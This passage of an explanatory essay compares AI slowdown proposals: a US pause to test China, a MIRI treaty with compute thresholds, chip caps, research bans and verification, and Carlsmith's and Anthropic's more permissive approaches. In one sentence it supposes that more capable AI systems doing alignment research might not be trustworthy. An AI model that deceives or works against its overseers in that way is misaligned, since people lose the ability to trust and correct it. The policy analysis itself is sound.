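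Lifland wants the United States to test China's intentions by pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. But the pause would use up the lead before anyone knew whether a deal was possible. With a six-month lead, negotiators would have less than six months to reach a deal, while nuclear arms treaties have often taken years.

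### A treaty that accepts losing the lead

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a much more drastic agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming generally more capable, possibly for decades. The researchers accept that this would cede the American lead, but think racing to superintelligence is worse because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did, so the treaty has to cover everyone.

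The treaty limits the total number of calculations developers may use to train a model. Training runs below 10²² calculations need no permission, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and anything larger is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, or four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at the scale they now consider normal.

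Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 would need roughly two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat at first. But they cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, the four-year job would take about five months, which is why they would also ban research on better algorithms.

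The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. Signs of this might include a record of alignment researchers solving problems over several years and wide agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would be enough, even if AI systems took over alignment research, because early systems might not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones might not be trustworthy.

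Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The treaty would give governments new powers to monitor chips and researchers, but they argue that without it, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development could concentrate power, but one of his main worries about international restraint is that it could do the same, particularly if one country enforces it by military dominance.

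### Research useful to both safety and capabilities

The treaty bans research based on what it could lead to, regardless of the researcher's intent. The ban covers research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, but allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Monitored training runs may use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of a violation.

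Under this rule, researchers could probably still study why an existing model lies. But the early work on RLHF would probably have been illegal without special approval, because it was a new way of training general models, even though its inventors wanted it for alignment. By preventing such discoveries, the treaty would largely remove the problem of deciding whom to tell about them, but nobody would get their safety benefit. It may also be hard to show that an alignment method works on more capable models while it is illegal to train them.

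Carlsmith would allow more, because he thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to give alignment researchers time. In his view, a good agreement should let them keep working with capable models and should allow the next generation once it is safe enough. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even more permissive, since it delays only research aimed at capabilities. Each of these approaches gives up some protection against spillover so that more alignment research can continue.

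### Checking a slowdown without exposing secrets

Checking how much computing a developer does is easier than checking what it has discovered. Under the treaty, governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and intelligence, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and might not need to see the weights or training data to do so. They would need regular physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do most of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some sensitive information might leak.

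Research is harder to monitor because a few people can do it without a large building. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. These measures might deter most researchers, but they could not rule out a secret state programme. Carlsmith points to the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of verification.

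A complete halt exposes fewer secrets than a slowdown in which developers need approval for each new model. Inspectors can enforce a halt mainly by measuring computing, but to approve a model they have to judge whether it is safe, which could require detailed knowledge of how its developer built it. A national regulator can keep that knowledge from the developer's competitors. But the United States and China would probably each assume that anything they told an international agency would reach the other through its staff. The leaked methods could then help the secret projects that the agreement was meant to prevent. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might eventually help evaluate models without revealing their secrets, but nobody has built a system that both governments would trust to do this.

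Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research to case-by-case approval. A cap would avoid some of these disclosures, because inspectors could check how much computing power a company used without assessing its research methods. Anthropic's waiting period should be even easier to check. METR's staff inside the company could look at which projects used a new model in its first 14 days and announce whether Anthropic had kept its promise, without describing the model or the projects. They would need complete records and the freedom to question how the company classified each project. No outside organisation is known to have such access to both American and Chinese developers.
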